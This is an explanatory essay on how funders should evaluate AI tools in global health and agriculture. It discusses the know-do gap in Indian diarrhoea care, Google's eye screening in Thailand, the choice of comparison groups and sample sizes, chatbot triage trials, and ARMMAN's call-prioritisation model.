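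In the interviews, 72.4 per cent of practitioners said they would give ORS, but only 17.4 per cent gave it to the actor. 71.9 per cent gave him antibiotics or other potentially harmful drugs without any ORS, though only 20.9 per cent had said they would. The average visit lasted 1.6 minutes.

The size of the gap between knowledge and practice depends on what counts as knowing the treatment. Most of the practitioners who mentioned ORS would have added drugs that the child didn't need. Only 3.5 per cent described fully correct treatment in the interview, and none gave it to the actor. Although most of these practitioners already knew about ORS, software could still teach them which drugs to leave out.

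Mohanan and colleagues concluded that more training would not be enough, but their survey could not show what else was wrong. In *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (2024), Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues tested three explanations on more than 2,000 providers in 253 towns in Bihar and Karnataka. They randomly chose whether the actor asked for ORS, asked for antibiotics or expressed no preference. Some of the actors with no preference said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, so the provider could not profit from recommending a more expensive drug. They also gave every provider in half of the towns a six-week supply of ORS.

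Before the experiment, 86 per cent of providers said they would give oral rehydration salts (ORS), according to *Identifying barriers to life-saving diarrhea care* (2024), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the study. Only 28 per cent gave ORS when the father expressed no preference, but 55 per cent gave it when he asked for it. The free supplies raised the share of providers who gave ORS by 7 percentage points. Removing the profit motive had no effect on average, though it raised the share at pharmacies by 9 points.

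Wagner and colleagues then applied the fifth step of the procedure, combining the effect of each cause with how common it was. They estimated that providers' mistaken beliefs about what patients want explain 42 per cent of the failure to prescribe ORS. ORS being out of stock explains 6 per cent and the profit motive 5 per cent, which leaves nearly half unexplained. Providers thought that only 18 per cent of their patients wanted ORS, but it was the most popular treatment in household surveys.

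The providers' belief had some basis, however. Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley (2013), in *Treatment of diarrhea in young children*, found that caregivers generally thought well of ORS, but in India 62 per cent named antibiotics as the strongest medicine and only 23 per cent named ORS. A survey that asked caregivers only about strength would have pointed to the wrong cause. When staff or patients explain a problem, it is therefore worth asking in more than one way and, if the decision is expensive, testing the explanation as Wagner and colleagues did.

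These results imply a low upper limit on what a tool that supplies knowledge can achieve. In Bihar, 72.4 per cent of practitioners knew about ORS and 17.4 per cent gave it, so about 24 per cent of those who knew acted on it. If software taught all the others and they acted on it at the same rate, about 24 per cent of all practitioners would give ORS, a gain of 7 percentage points. If instead every practitioner who already knew about ORS gave it, the gain would be 55 points.

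A developer could reply that, besides informing the practitioner, a prompt during the visit might remind one who is hurried or help persuade a parent who expects antibiotics. This is plausible, but it is different from the claim that practitioners lack knowledge, and it needs its own test. Practitioners can also ignore a prompt, so researchers have to measure whether they follow it, as they did for AI Consult in Kenya.

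Bihar also provides some evidence on what happens when a programme supplies expertise remotely. Mohanan and colleagues collected their data before a large telemedicine programme began there. The $23 million programme had little effect on how children were treated or how many fell ill, according to IndiaSpend's *Diarrhoea, Pneumonia Kill Bihar Children, But Parents Shun Award-Winning Facilities*, though the organisation running it called the evaluation incomplete. The know-do gap may not be the main reason, because parents would pay only for services they could not get locally.

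### When knowledge or specialists are missing

The same practitioners in Bihar did lack knowledge about pneumonia. When an interviewer described a child with fever, a cough and trouble breathing, only 8.8 per cent named the correct drug treatment. Fewer than a quarter asked whether the child was breathing fast, a basic sign of the disease. Actors who presented a pneumonia case received correct drugs from 13.0 per cent of practitioners, so the practitioners had little knowledge that they were failing to use. A funder who had studied only diarrhoea would have wrongly concluded that lack of knowledge was not the problem in these villages.

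*Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* reports that 35.7 per cent of community health workers in Ethiopia had good knowledge of the signs of pneumonia and 19.8 per cent checked for them. The table below repeats the Bihar calculation for three groups. The calculation assumes that everyone who did the task knew about it, and that newly informed workers would behave like those who already knew.

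| Task | Knew | Did | Most that full knowledge could add | Most that acting on existing knowledge could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving ORS in Bihar | 72% | 17% | 7 points | 55 points |
| Giving ORS in Bihar and Karnataka | 86% | 28% | 5 points | 58 points |
| Checking for signs of pneumonia in Ethiopia | 36% | 20% | 36 points | 16 points |

Software that guides health workers through the signs of pneumonia could help much more in Ethiopia than software that recommends ORS could in Bihar. The pneumonia software may still be no better than a printed chart.

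Knowledge also has some value where the know-do gap is wide. Das and Hammer found that doctors who knew more also did more for their patients. Lamberti, Fischer Walker and colleagues (2015), in *The Association between Provider Practice and Knowledge of ORS and Zinc Supplementation*, observed private practitioners in three Indian states and found that those who knew more about ORS and zinc, another treatment for diarrhoea, were more likely to prescribe them. Neither study shows that teaching practitioners who know less would have the same effect, because those who study harder may also be more conscientious.

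Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) makes a similar distinction at the country level. It argues that AI is promising where the main obstacle is a lack of information, such as when there is no warning or too few people can make a diagnosis. AI's effects are much less clear where the obstacle is poor infrastructure or weak delivery. Many problems involve both, as Google found when it took an accurate eye-screening model to Thailand.

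### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Thailand had a severe shortage of eye specialists. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of the specialists worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise. The health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes for retinopathy each year.

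Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, describe how screening worked before clinics used the AI. Nurses photographed patients' retinas and assessed the photographs themselves, then sent them to a specialist, usually at another site. Most nurses felt able to tell whether disease was present but not how severe it was. They emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist typically replied one to two weeks later. The whole process could take up to 10 weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's model detected signs of the disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy and could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes, so it was aimed at a step that really did keep patients waiting.

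The Google team visited 11 clinics over eight months to see how nurses used the model. As mentioned earlier, it rejected more than a fifth of photographs, partly because of the light in the clinics. Its developers had set it to refuse poor images, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour. Nurses also had to upload each photograph to Google's servers. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that her clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours.

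Rejected photographs were a problem mainly because patients then had to travel. Under the study's rules, patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Some nurses were annoyed because they believed the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes.

Even an accurate model misses patients when it rejects their photographs. Suppose that 100 patients have disease that threatens their sight, and that the model rejects the photographs of 20 and catches 91 per cent of cases among the other 80. It then finds about 73 patients. The 20 whose photographs were rejected must travel for a diagnosis, and if half of them do, the total rises to 83 at most. All of these patients must then get to a hospital for treatment, however quickly the model gave its result.

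Google changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review the rejected photographs alongside the patients' records, so the clinic no longer referred all these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved some of them a needless journey, but it again used the time of specialists, who were in short supply.

In the interviews, several nurses also said that doctors dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us") and that they hoped the model would back them up. No accuracy test would have found this problem. If nurses are often right and doctors ignore them, letting nurses refer patients directly might remove part of the delay without any AI. The model could still help nurses judge how severe the disease was, which direct referral would not do.

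The fieldwork does not show that the model was bad at reading photographs. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020, around the time of the fieldwork. The model caught 91.4 per cent of cases that threatened sight, while retinal specialists checking the same photographs caught 84.8 per cent, and it raised false alarms about as rarely as they did. The trial measured detection, so it cannot show whether fewer patients lost their sight.

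Image quality varied widely. A 2026 review in the trade magazine Retinal Physician reported that between 8 and 39 per cent of images in Thailand were rejected. An average can therefore hide clinics where the model is close to useless until someone improves the lighting or the camera. Thailand's Ministry of Public Health has also registered a study of expanding AI screening that compares the AI with screening by health workers. That comparison is more useful to a ministry than another accuracy score, especially if the study also counts how many patients reach treatment.

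Newer models may work better on dark photographs, and a program that runs on the camera would not need the internet, but patients would still have to travel for treatment.

### Signs of a bad diagnosis

A reviewer can often tell from a proposal that nobody has investigated the cause. Several signs are worth looking for:

- The problem is the absence of the product. If a proposal defines the problem as "no AI triage in rural clinics", buying AI triage solves it by definition, whether or not any patient gets better.
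- The only evidence is a large shortage. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, cite a projected global shortfall of about 10 million health workers by 2030. The figure is alarming, but it can't tell a funder whether 40 particular clinics lose more patients to wrong diagnoses or to empty shelves.
- The promised benefit is as large as the whole problem. Brey and colleagues also cite an estimate that 8.6 million deaths a year in 137 countries are linked to inadequate access to good care. Those deaths have many causes, and a diagnostic tool can prevent only some of those that involve a wrong or late diagnosis.
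- Test scores stand in for practice. Anyone who had only interviewed the Bihar practitioners would have thought that most children with diarrhoea were getting ORS.
- The plan ends with an alert. Brey and colleagues, two of whom work for the Gates Foundation, warn that prediction tools which do not support action "only add to workload". A proposal should name the person who will respond to each alert and explain how that person will find the time.
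- Only the people running the project explain the cause. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, interviewed 17 developers and subject experts from eight AI projects and found that human resources mattered more than technical expertise alone. This is useful advice on building a tool, but patients and farmers may give different reasons for why they needed help in the first place.
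- The explanation is the same everywhere. Districts A and B needed different remedies, and so did diarrhoea and pneumonia in the same Bihar villages. A developer who has measured the losses should be able to name some places where the tool would not be worth buying.

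## Choosing the low-tech comparison

The choice of comparison group limits what a trial can show. In the invented district B, keeping medicine in stock would help nine times as many children as perfect diagnosis. A trial that gave a diagnostic tool to half of B's clinics and left the other half alone could not show this, because neither half would get the medicine. The five common choices below run roughly from easiest to hardest for an AI tool to beat.

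| The comparison group gets | If the AI group does better, the tool | A fair choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a place on a waiting list | Is better than going without | People have no help now and nobody could offer them any other kind |
| Usual care | Improves on today's service, faults included | The funder can add the tool but can't change anything else |
| Usual care, properly staffed and stocked | Adds something that staff and supplies don't | Shortages cause much of the problem |
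| A simple tool for the same task | Is better than a text message, paper chart or fixed rule | Such a tool exists or would be easy to make |
| A free chatbot | Adds something to what people can already get | Users have phones, internet access and a language the chatbot handles well |

The order of the alternatives varies by place. A free chatbot is not a usable alternative in a village without a phone signal, and a bad leaflet may be easier to outperform than a good clinic.

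### When each comparison is fair

In the *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (NEJM AI, 2025), people who used the chatbot straight away improved more than people on a waiting list for it. That result is useful for someone who would otherwise get no therapy. But people who talk to a friendly program every few days also get attention, a routine and a reason to expect to feel better. A self-help book or a weekly call from a volunteer might do as much. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help because they know treatment is coming, so they could do worse than if they had never joined the trial. Comparison with a waiting list can't separate these effects from the effect of the therapy itself. In the HPV trial described earlier, the chatbots also looked good compared with no message, but the government text did at least as well as the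 chatbots.

Waiting lists are more useful when a ministry already plans to give every clinic the tool but can't do so all at once. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* describes a trial in 32 Rwandan health centres, half of which gave standard care for five months before receiving the software. Patients at those centres still saw a clinician, so the trial in effect compared the software with usual care.

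Usual care is the right comparison for a ministry that has settled the rest of its budget and only wants to know whether to add the tool. But usual care can be so poor that almost any organised effort improves on it. If half the clinics in a trial get software, new thermometers and a week of training, and the other half get nothing, the software's apparent benefit will include the effects of the thermometers and the training.

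Evaluators can avoid mistaking the effect of better equipment and training for the effect of a digital tool by improving the comparison clinics too. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a program called ePOCT+ in Tanzania. The comparison clinics received tablets for recording data, any missing thermometers and weighing scales, and the same refresher training in treating sick children. This makes a trial more expensive, but a funder who suspects that shortages are the real problem has few other ways to check.

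A comparison with a simple tool can make a benefit look much smaller, as happened with an earlier version of the same program. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* reports a trial among children with fever in Dar es Salaam, where clinicians using the new program prescribed antibiotics to 11 per cent of children. The randomised comparison was with an older, simpler set of electronic rules, under which 30 per cent received antibiotics. In routine care, which the researchers observed separately, 95 per cent did. The reduction was therefore 84 percentage points compared with routine care, but 19 compared with the older rules. The smaller figure is the better guide for a clinic that could have had the older rules. It is still a large improvement, and 43 per cent fewer children failed to recover with the new program, so a strong comparison doesn't always count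 against the newer tool.

Free chatbots have become serious rivals to paid health tools. ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, is free and available at all hours, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Products built for medicine aren't necessarily better than general ones. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a 2026 paper in which three general-purpose models outscored two specialist products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on every test.

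*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) shows how to make this comparison. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. They compared a chatbot that had only minimal instructions with two versions of an AI agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The chatbot was a demanding comparison, but the survey was a much less demanding measure because participants answered it immediately after the conversation, before they had seen a doctor.

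### How many people each comparison needs

Suppose that 50 per cent of patients complete a course of treatment without reminders. Weekly text messages raise the rate to 62 per cent, and an AI assistant used instead raises it to 65 per cent. The developer compares the assistant with no reminders and claims a gain of 15 percentage points. A clinic that could send text messages would gain only 3 points by buying the assistant instead.

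These two differences need trials of very different sizes. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients expected to complete treatment in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm (the significance level), and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the power). The part in square brackets measures how much the results would vary by chance. For the assistant against no reminders, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.15², or about 170 people.

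| Comparison | Difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant against no reminders | 15 points | About 170 |
| Text messages against no reminders | 12 points | About 265 |
| AI assistant against text messages | 3 points | About 4,000 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a gap one-fifth as wide needs roughly 25 times as many people. A trial needs still more if some patients drop out, or if it randomizes whole clinics instead of individuals. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each extra patient there adds less information. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per clinic and the ICC, or intracluster correlation, measures how similar results are within a clinic. With 100 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.01, the required sample rises from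 4,000 to about 8,000.

A developer may try to save money by running all three groups with 170 people each. Such a trial would probably detect the assistant's benefit over no reminders, but its estimate of the assistant's advantage over text messages would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If the estimate were 3 points, the assistant might be anywhere from 7 points worse than the texts to 13 points better. That result would not prove that the two work equally well.

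A funder may not need to detect a difference as small as 3 points. If the assistant costs so much more than text messages that only a 10-point advantage would justify it, the trial has to distinguish 62 per cent from 72 per cent, which takes about 340 people in each group. It is better to decide on the smallest worthwhile difference before the trial, because afterwards people will be tempted to choose a figure that suits the result.

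Subtracting the 12 points in one published trial from the 15 in another is safe only if the patients and their usual care were alike in both. Reviews that combine many trials can hide the same problem. For example, Jain, Bodade and Pati (2025), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) on Clinical Outcomes*, plan to review software that advises health workers in poorer countries. They will accept comparisons with health systems that lack such software or that make decisions in the traditional way. The review could show whether the software is better than no software, but a ministry choosing between a tablet and a printed chart would need trials that compared those two.

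### Chatbots against people's usual methods

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with whatever people would normally do at home. Three doctors wrote ten short cases about a person with symptoms and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024 and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two cases.

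The participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use any other method. Most of the fourth group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Everyone had to say what kind of care the patient needed and which conditions they had considered.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of each case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The comparison group chose the right care about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. At those odds, if a third of the chatbot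 users named one, nearly half of the comparison group did.

Random guessing among the five levels of care would be right 20 per cent of the time, so a comparison with guessing would have made the chatbots seem to double people's accuracy.

The transcripts show where the models' knowledge was lost.

| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full case | 94.9% |
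| Model talks to a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the first loss arose because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the important symptoms, and in 9 of those the rest never came up. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

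The second loss came when participants picked from the models' suggestions. The models' replies contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Tests without human participants did not predict these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it answered correctly. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did poorly on different cases than people did.

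The participants weren't ill, and a frightened person might search more or less carefully. The cases also involved common conditions, for which search engines work well, and British users have a good public website. The results could favour chatbots more in a country where the alternative is a neighbour's advice.

### Whether newer models change the result

The models in this trial are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical tests, but doubt that this will necessarily help real users. Three studies from 2026 offer evidence on this.

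*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their symptoms to an AI. It randomly assigned each user either to lead the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot, or to be interviewed by the AI. The AI's diagnoses were on average 27.6 per cent more accurate in the interviews, judged against diagnoses that some users had received from a health professional. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the first loss by making the AI ask more questions. But the study did not measure what users decided to do, and it had no group without AI.

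Ordinary chatbots still didn't always ask questions before giving advice. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent three models vague opening messages, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", in July 2026. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended home treatment before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced this to none. Even with the instruction, when a patient with diabetes who had skipped insulin reported vomiting, only one of the three models immediately asked about long-term illness or medicines. The study used four invented cases and no real patients, so it demonstrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

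The way researchers pose the question also affects the score. The test of ChatGPT Health found that it recommended care that was too slow in more than half of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that much of this came from making the model choose a letter from A to D and forbidding it to ask questions. In their test of a severe asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. They used other models and wrote most of the cases themselves, so the original result may still hold for ChatGPT Health. Across all their cases, five recent models were right 70.1 per cent of the time when they could answer freely.

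Developers can therefore reasonably argue that the 2024 figures are out of date, at least for the first loss. None of these three studies measured whether people made better decisions with a newer model than with a search engine. A company that wants to offer medical advice to millions of people could afford to find out by repeating Bean and colleagues' trial with its current model. Payments to the 1,298 participants came to about £2,900, at £2.25 each, though staff and software cost extra.

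### Rwandan clinicians as the comparison

An AI tool meant for health workers needs a different comparison from one meant for the public. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in Rwanda to record questions about typical patients. These workers have limited medical training and are often the first people a sick villager sees. Local nurses accepted 5,609 of the questions. Rwandan general practitioners and nurses then wrote answers, as did five LLMs. Experts scored the answers to about 500 questions on 11 criteria, using a scale of 1 to 5.

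All five models scored higher than the clinicians. The best, Gemini-2, averaged 4.56 in English, 0.83 points above the general practitioners. Scores fell by an average of 0.15 points in Kinyarwanda, the national language, but four models still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced unusable text. An LLM's answer cost less than half a US cent, while a general practitioner's cost $5.43, a figure probably inflated by consulting fees. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports a similar advantage for LLMs in Kenya.

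This is strong evidence that the models have enough medical knowledge to be useful, but much weaker evidence that they would improve care. The health workers had a day's training in describing a case fully. Nurses were then told to reject any question that lacked essential information, ignored the required format or was inaudible, and they rejected 1,534 of 7,143. The study therefore removed in advance the kind of omission that did so much damage in the British trial. Nobody acted on the answers, so the study also couldn't show whether health workers would follow them or patients would recover.

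The scoring may also have favoured the models. Clinicians wrote shorter answers and were marked down most for leaving out important information, where general practitioners averaged 3.38, compared with 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material. A health worker treating a feverish child may prefer the shorter answer.

The study also compared the LLMs with a service that Rwanda doesn't have, using replies written by clinicians to represent what a health worker might get from a remote advice line. Rwandan community health workers instead follow a national set of decision rules, which 1,500 of them had on a smartphone app by December 2024, according to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*. The app's fixed questions may miss unusual illnesses, so an LLM could add a lot. A trial could test this by giving some workers the app alone and others the app with an LLM, then following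 their patients.

Such a trial should include the cost of supervision. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked an LLM one question every working day, having experts check the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even if the experts were paid a tenth of what the study paid them. Generating the answers would cost very little by comparison.

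### Simple tools need evidence too

A paper chart or a fixed set of rules can fail for the same reasons as an AI tool, so a funder shouldn't assume that the simpler option works. The Tanzanian trial of ePOCT+ is one of the more encouraging cases. The program uses fixed rules to prompt a clinician to check particular signs in a sick child and run quick tests where needed, and then to propose a diagnosis and treatment. Its main purpose was to cut unnecessary antibiotic use, which helps bacteria become resistant.

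Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 20 health facilities to ePOCT+ and 20 to usual care, and enrolled 44,306 consultations. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 23.2 per cent of first visits with ePOCT+ and 70.1 per cent with usual care. Fewer antibiotics could have left more children ill, so the researchers phoned or visited families a week later. They had decided in advance to accept at most a 30 per cent higher risk that a child had not improved or had gone into hospital unexpectedly. One of these outcomes occurred in 3.7 per cent of children with ePOCT+ and 3.8 per cent with usual care, and the results ruled out an increase in risk of more than about 10 per cent.

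The reduction in antibiotics may be smaller than it looks. The main figures left out the quarter of visits in which clinicians did not complete the program. If every visit without a recorded treatment is counted as ending in an antibiotic prescription, the difference falls from 46 to 34 percentage points. The figures also relied on what clinicians recorded. Observers who sat in on 450 consultations saw antibiotics prescribed in 37.3 per cent of visits with ePOCT+ and 76.4 per cent without, according to *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* reports that clinicians still skipped many of the recommended checks.

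Besides the software, the clinics also received a blood test that helps identify serious infections, a device for measuring oxygen levels, visits from mentors every two to three months, and regular figures comparing their prescribing with other clinics'. The comparison clinics had none of these, so the trial shows that the whole package works but not how much the software contributed. Similar programs in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda reduced antibiotic use less or not at all. A funder who wants to use ePOCT+ as the comparison for an AI tool should therefore give both groups the same tests and mentoring.

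The BetterBirth trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had a more disappointing result. It tested the World Health Organization's Safe Childbirth Checklist, which covers 28 practices such as washing hands and giving a drug to prevent heavy bleeding. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues randomly assigned one facility in each of 60 matched pairs to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching, while the other continued as before (*Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, 2017).

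The researchers hoped to reduce deaths and serious complications from 60 per 1,000 births to 51. By the formula above, detecting this reduction would take about 10,000 women in each group if they randomly assigned each woman individually. Because they randomly assigned whole facilities instead, they planned for 85,982 women in each group, and eventually enrolled 157,689 in total.

Coaching changed what birth attendants did. After two months, those with the checklist carried out 73 per cent of the practices that observers measured, against 42 per cent in the comparison facilities. Four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62 and 44 per cent. But the share of births involving a death or serious complication in the first week was almost the same in both groups, at 15.1 per cent with the checklist and 15.3 per cent without. The result is compatible with anything from a 17 per cent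 reduction in risk to an 18 per cent increase. That range only just includes the 15 per cent reduction the researchers had hoped for, and a health ministry has no good reason to expect one based on this trial.

Semrau and colleagues argue that the practices save lives but that attendants may not have followed them often enough. Adherence to hand hygiene, for example, reached only 35 per cent. Skills, supplies and hospital care for difficult births may also have fallen short. *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* provides some evidence that the practices save lives. Among 3,274 observed births in the trial, each additional practice was associated with 18 per cent lower odds that the baby was stillborn or died in the first week. But attendants may manage more of the practices when a birth is going well, so this doesn't show that the practices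 prevented deaths.

BetterBirth was not especially cheap either, since coaches made about 42 day-long visits to each facility. A developer who showed that an AI assistant raised adherence as much as this coaching did, at a lower cost, would have a useful result about training, but would still have to count deaths to claim that the assistant saves lives.

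## Deciding what counts as success and who decides it

BetterBirth was a success if judged by good practice during births, but not if judged by deaths. AI projects offer many more things to count, and their managers can usually find some measure that looks good. The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which covers tools that produce text, speech or images, such as chatbots, sorts the possible measures into four levels. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, consulted 30 experts and published the Playbook in April with IDinsight and a funder called The Agency Fund.

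| Level | Question | Who leads the work | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Engineers, helped by subject experts | Scores on 30 to 50 typical requests, including a safety measure, with a pass mark agreed before launch |
| Product | Do people start using it and keep using it? | Product managers | Counts of people who use it once and who come back, and a test of one improvement |
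| User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | User researchers and behavioural scientists | One record of behaviour, a short survey, an outside check that these relate to real results, and an early warning of harm |
| Impact | Does it improve health, learning or income? | Economists and other social scientists, ideally independent | A comparison with a counterfactual, using one fixed version or a few, with cost data |

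Failure at one level usually rules out success at the next, since a tool that nobody opens can't raise anyone's income. But people may open a tool every day and earn no more than before.

### FarmerChat at each level

FarmerChat is a chatbot that advises small-scale farmers on crops, pests and livestock by voice, text and photograph. The non-profit Digital Green built it, and about 1.6 million farmers in six countries use it. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* discusses FarmerChat at each of the four levels. Digital Green's chief executive is one of the paper's two authors, so it is partly the developer's own account.

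In one crop test, the model retrieved an average of 26% of the correct responses before further training and more than 50% after it. That is a large improvement, but the model may still leave out almost half of what a farmer needs to know. Results also improved much less for some crops than for others.

At the product level, removing a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21 per cent. When a phone company stopped charging for the data, farmers asked 31 per cent more questions. Both changes increased use of the app but did not improve its answers. People who looked at the app's picture stories stayed longer, but the researchers concede that some may have been confused.

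About seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had taken practical action on their farms because of the advice. Such a survey leaves out farmers who never installed the app, and some users may give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Trust is another common measure, and 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* found that most of the 450 Kenyan users interviewed trusted the advice. However, Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that trust rises when the advice matches farmers' own experience, so trust could be highest where the chatbot adds least to what farmers already know.

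A farmer can get good advice, believe it, and still be unable to use it. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (2026), Rhishi Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies a pest in her maize, and points out that "knowing the problem doesn't pay for the solution".

Only an impact-level trial can show whether farmers end up better off. Digital Green is running randomised trials with the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) and the University of Bordeaux. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes one that will cover 600 Kenyan villages over two growing seasons and measure farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and household income.

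*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues) advises funders not to demand an impact trial too early, because an unreliable or unused product will almost certainly fail it. This is sensible, but it gives developers a reason to stay at the cheaper levels of evaluation for years. A funder can prevent this by agreeing with the developer at the start on the number of users or the date at which the trial must begin.

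### How an AI model chose which mothers to phone

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, has tested its AI at the product level and then looked for effects on health. Its mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers a short recorded health message every week. About 22 per cent drop out within three months. Health workers can phone mothers to encourage them to keep listening, but have time to call only a few.

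Researchers from Google, Harvard and ARMMAN built a model to choose whom to call. Each week it classes a mother as "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. It uses records of earlier mothers to estimate how likely she is to be engaging next week, with and without a call.

Suppose a call would raise Asha's chance of listening next week from 10 to 40 per cent, Bina's from 60 to 70 and Chitra's from 5 to 8. If it considered only next week, the model would choose Asha, because the call would help her most, although Chitra is the most likely to drop out. To take later weeks into account as well, the model ranks mothers by a number called the Whittle index:

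W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

Here s is the mother's current state and Q is the total listening expected from her over time, with later weeks counting for less. λ is an imaginary bonus that the planner receives for each week without a call. If the bonus must be large to make skipping the call as attractive as making it, the call is valuable, and the mother goes near the top of the list.

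*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week test of the model on 23,003 mothers, randomly divided into three groups. All three groups kept receiving the recorded messages. In the first, health workers also phoned about 225 mothers a week whom the model had chosen. In the second, they made the same number of calls in order of enrolment, a rotation that needs no AI. In the third, ARMMAN phoned only mothers who asked for a call.

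| Comparison | Reduction in lost engagement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI-chosen calls against no calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Rotation against no calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| AI-chosen calls against rotation | 28.3% | 0.098 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two arrangements worked equally well. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the AI-chosen calls did better than no calls, but the trial did not establish that they did better than rotation. Mate and colleagues call the difference from rotation significant because they also accept p-values below 0.1. The large estimated difference makes a real advantage for the AI fairly likely, but a funder would want to see the result repeated.

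The 32 per cent also makes the effect sound larger than it is. Compared with the start of the trial, the no-call group lost 1,944 weeks of listening, and the AI-chosen calls prevented the loss of 622 of them. On average, that is about 89 more mothers listening each week in a group of 7,668, or one extra week of listening for every two or three calls.

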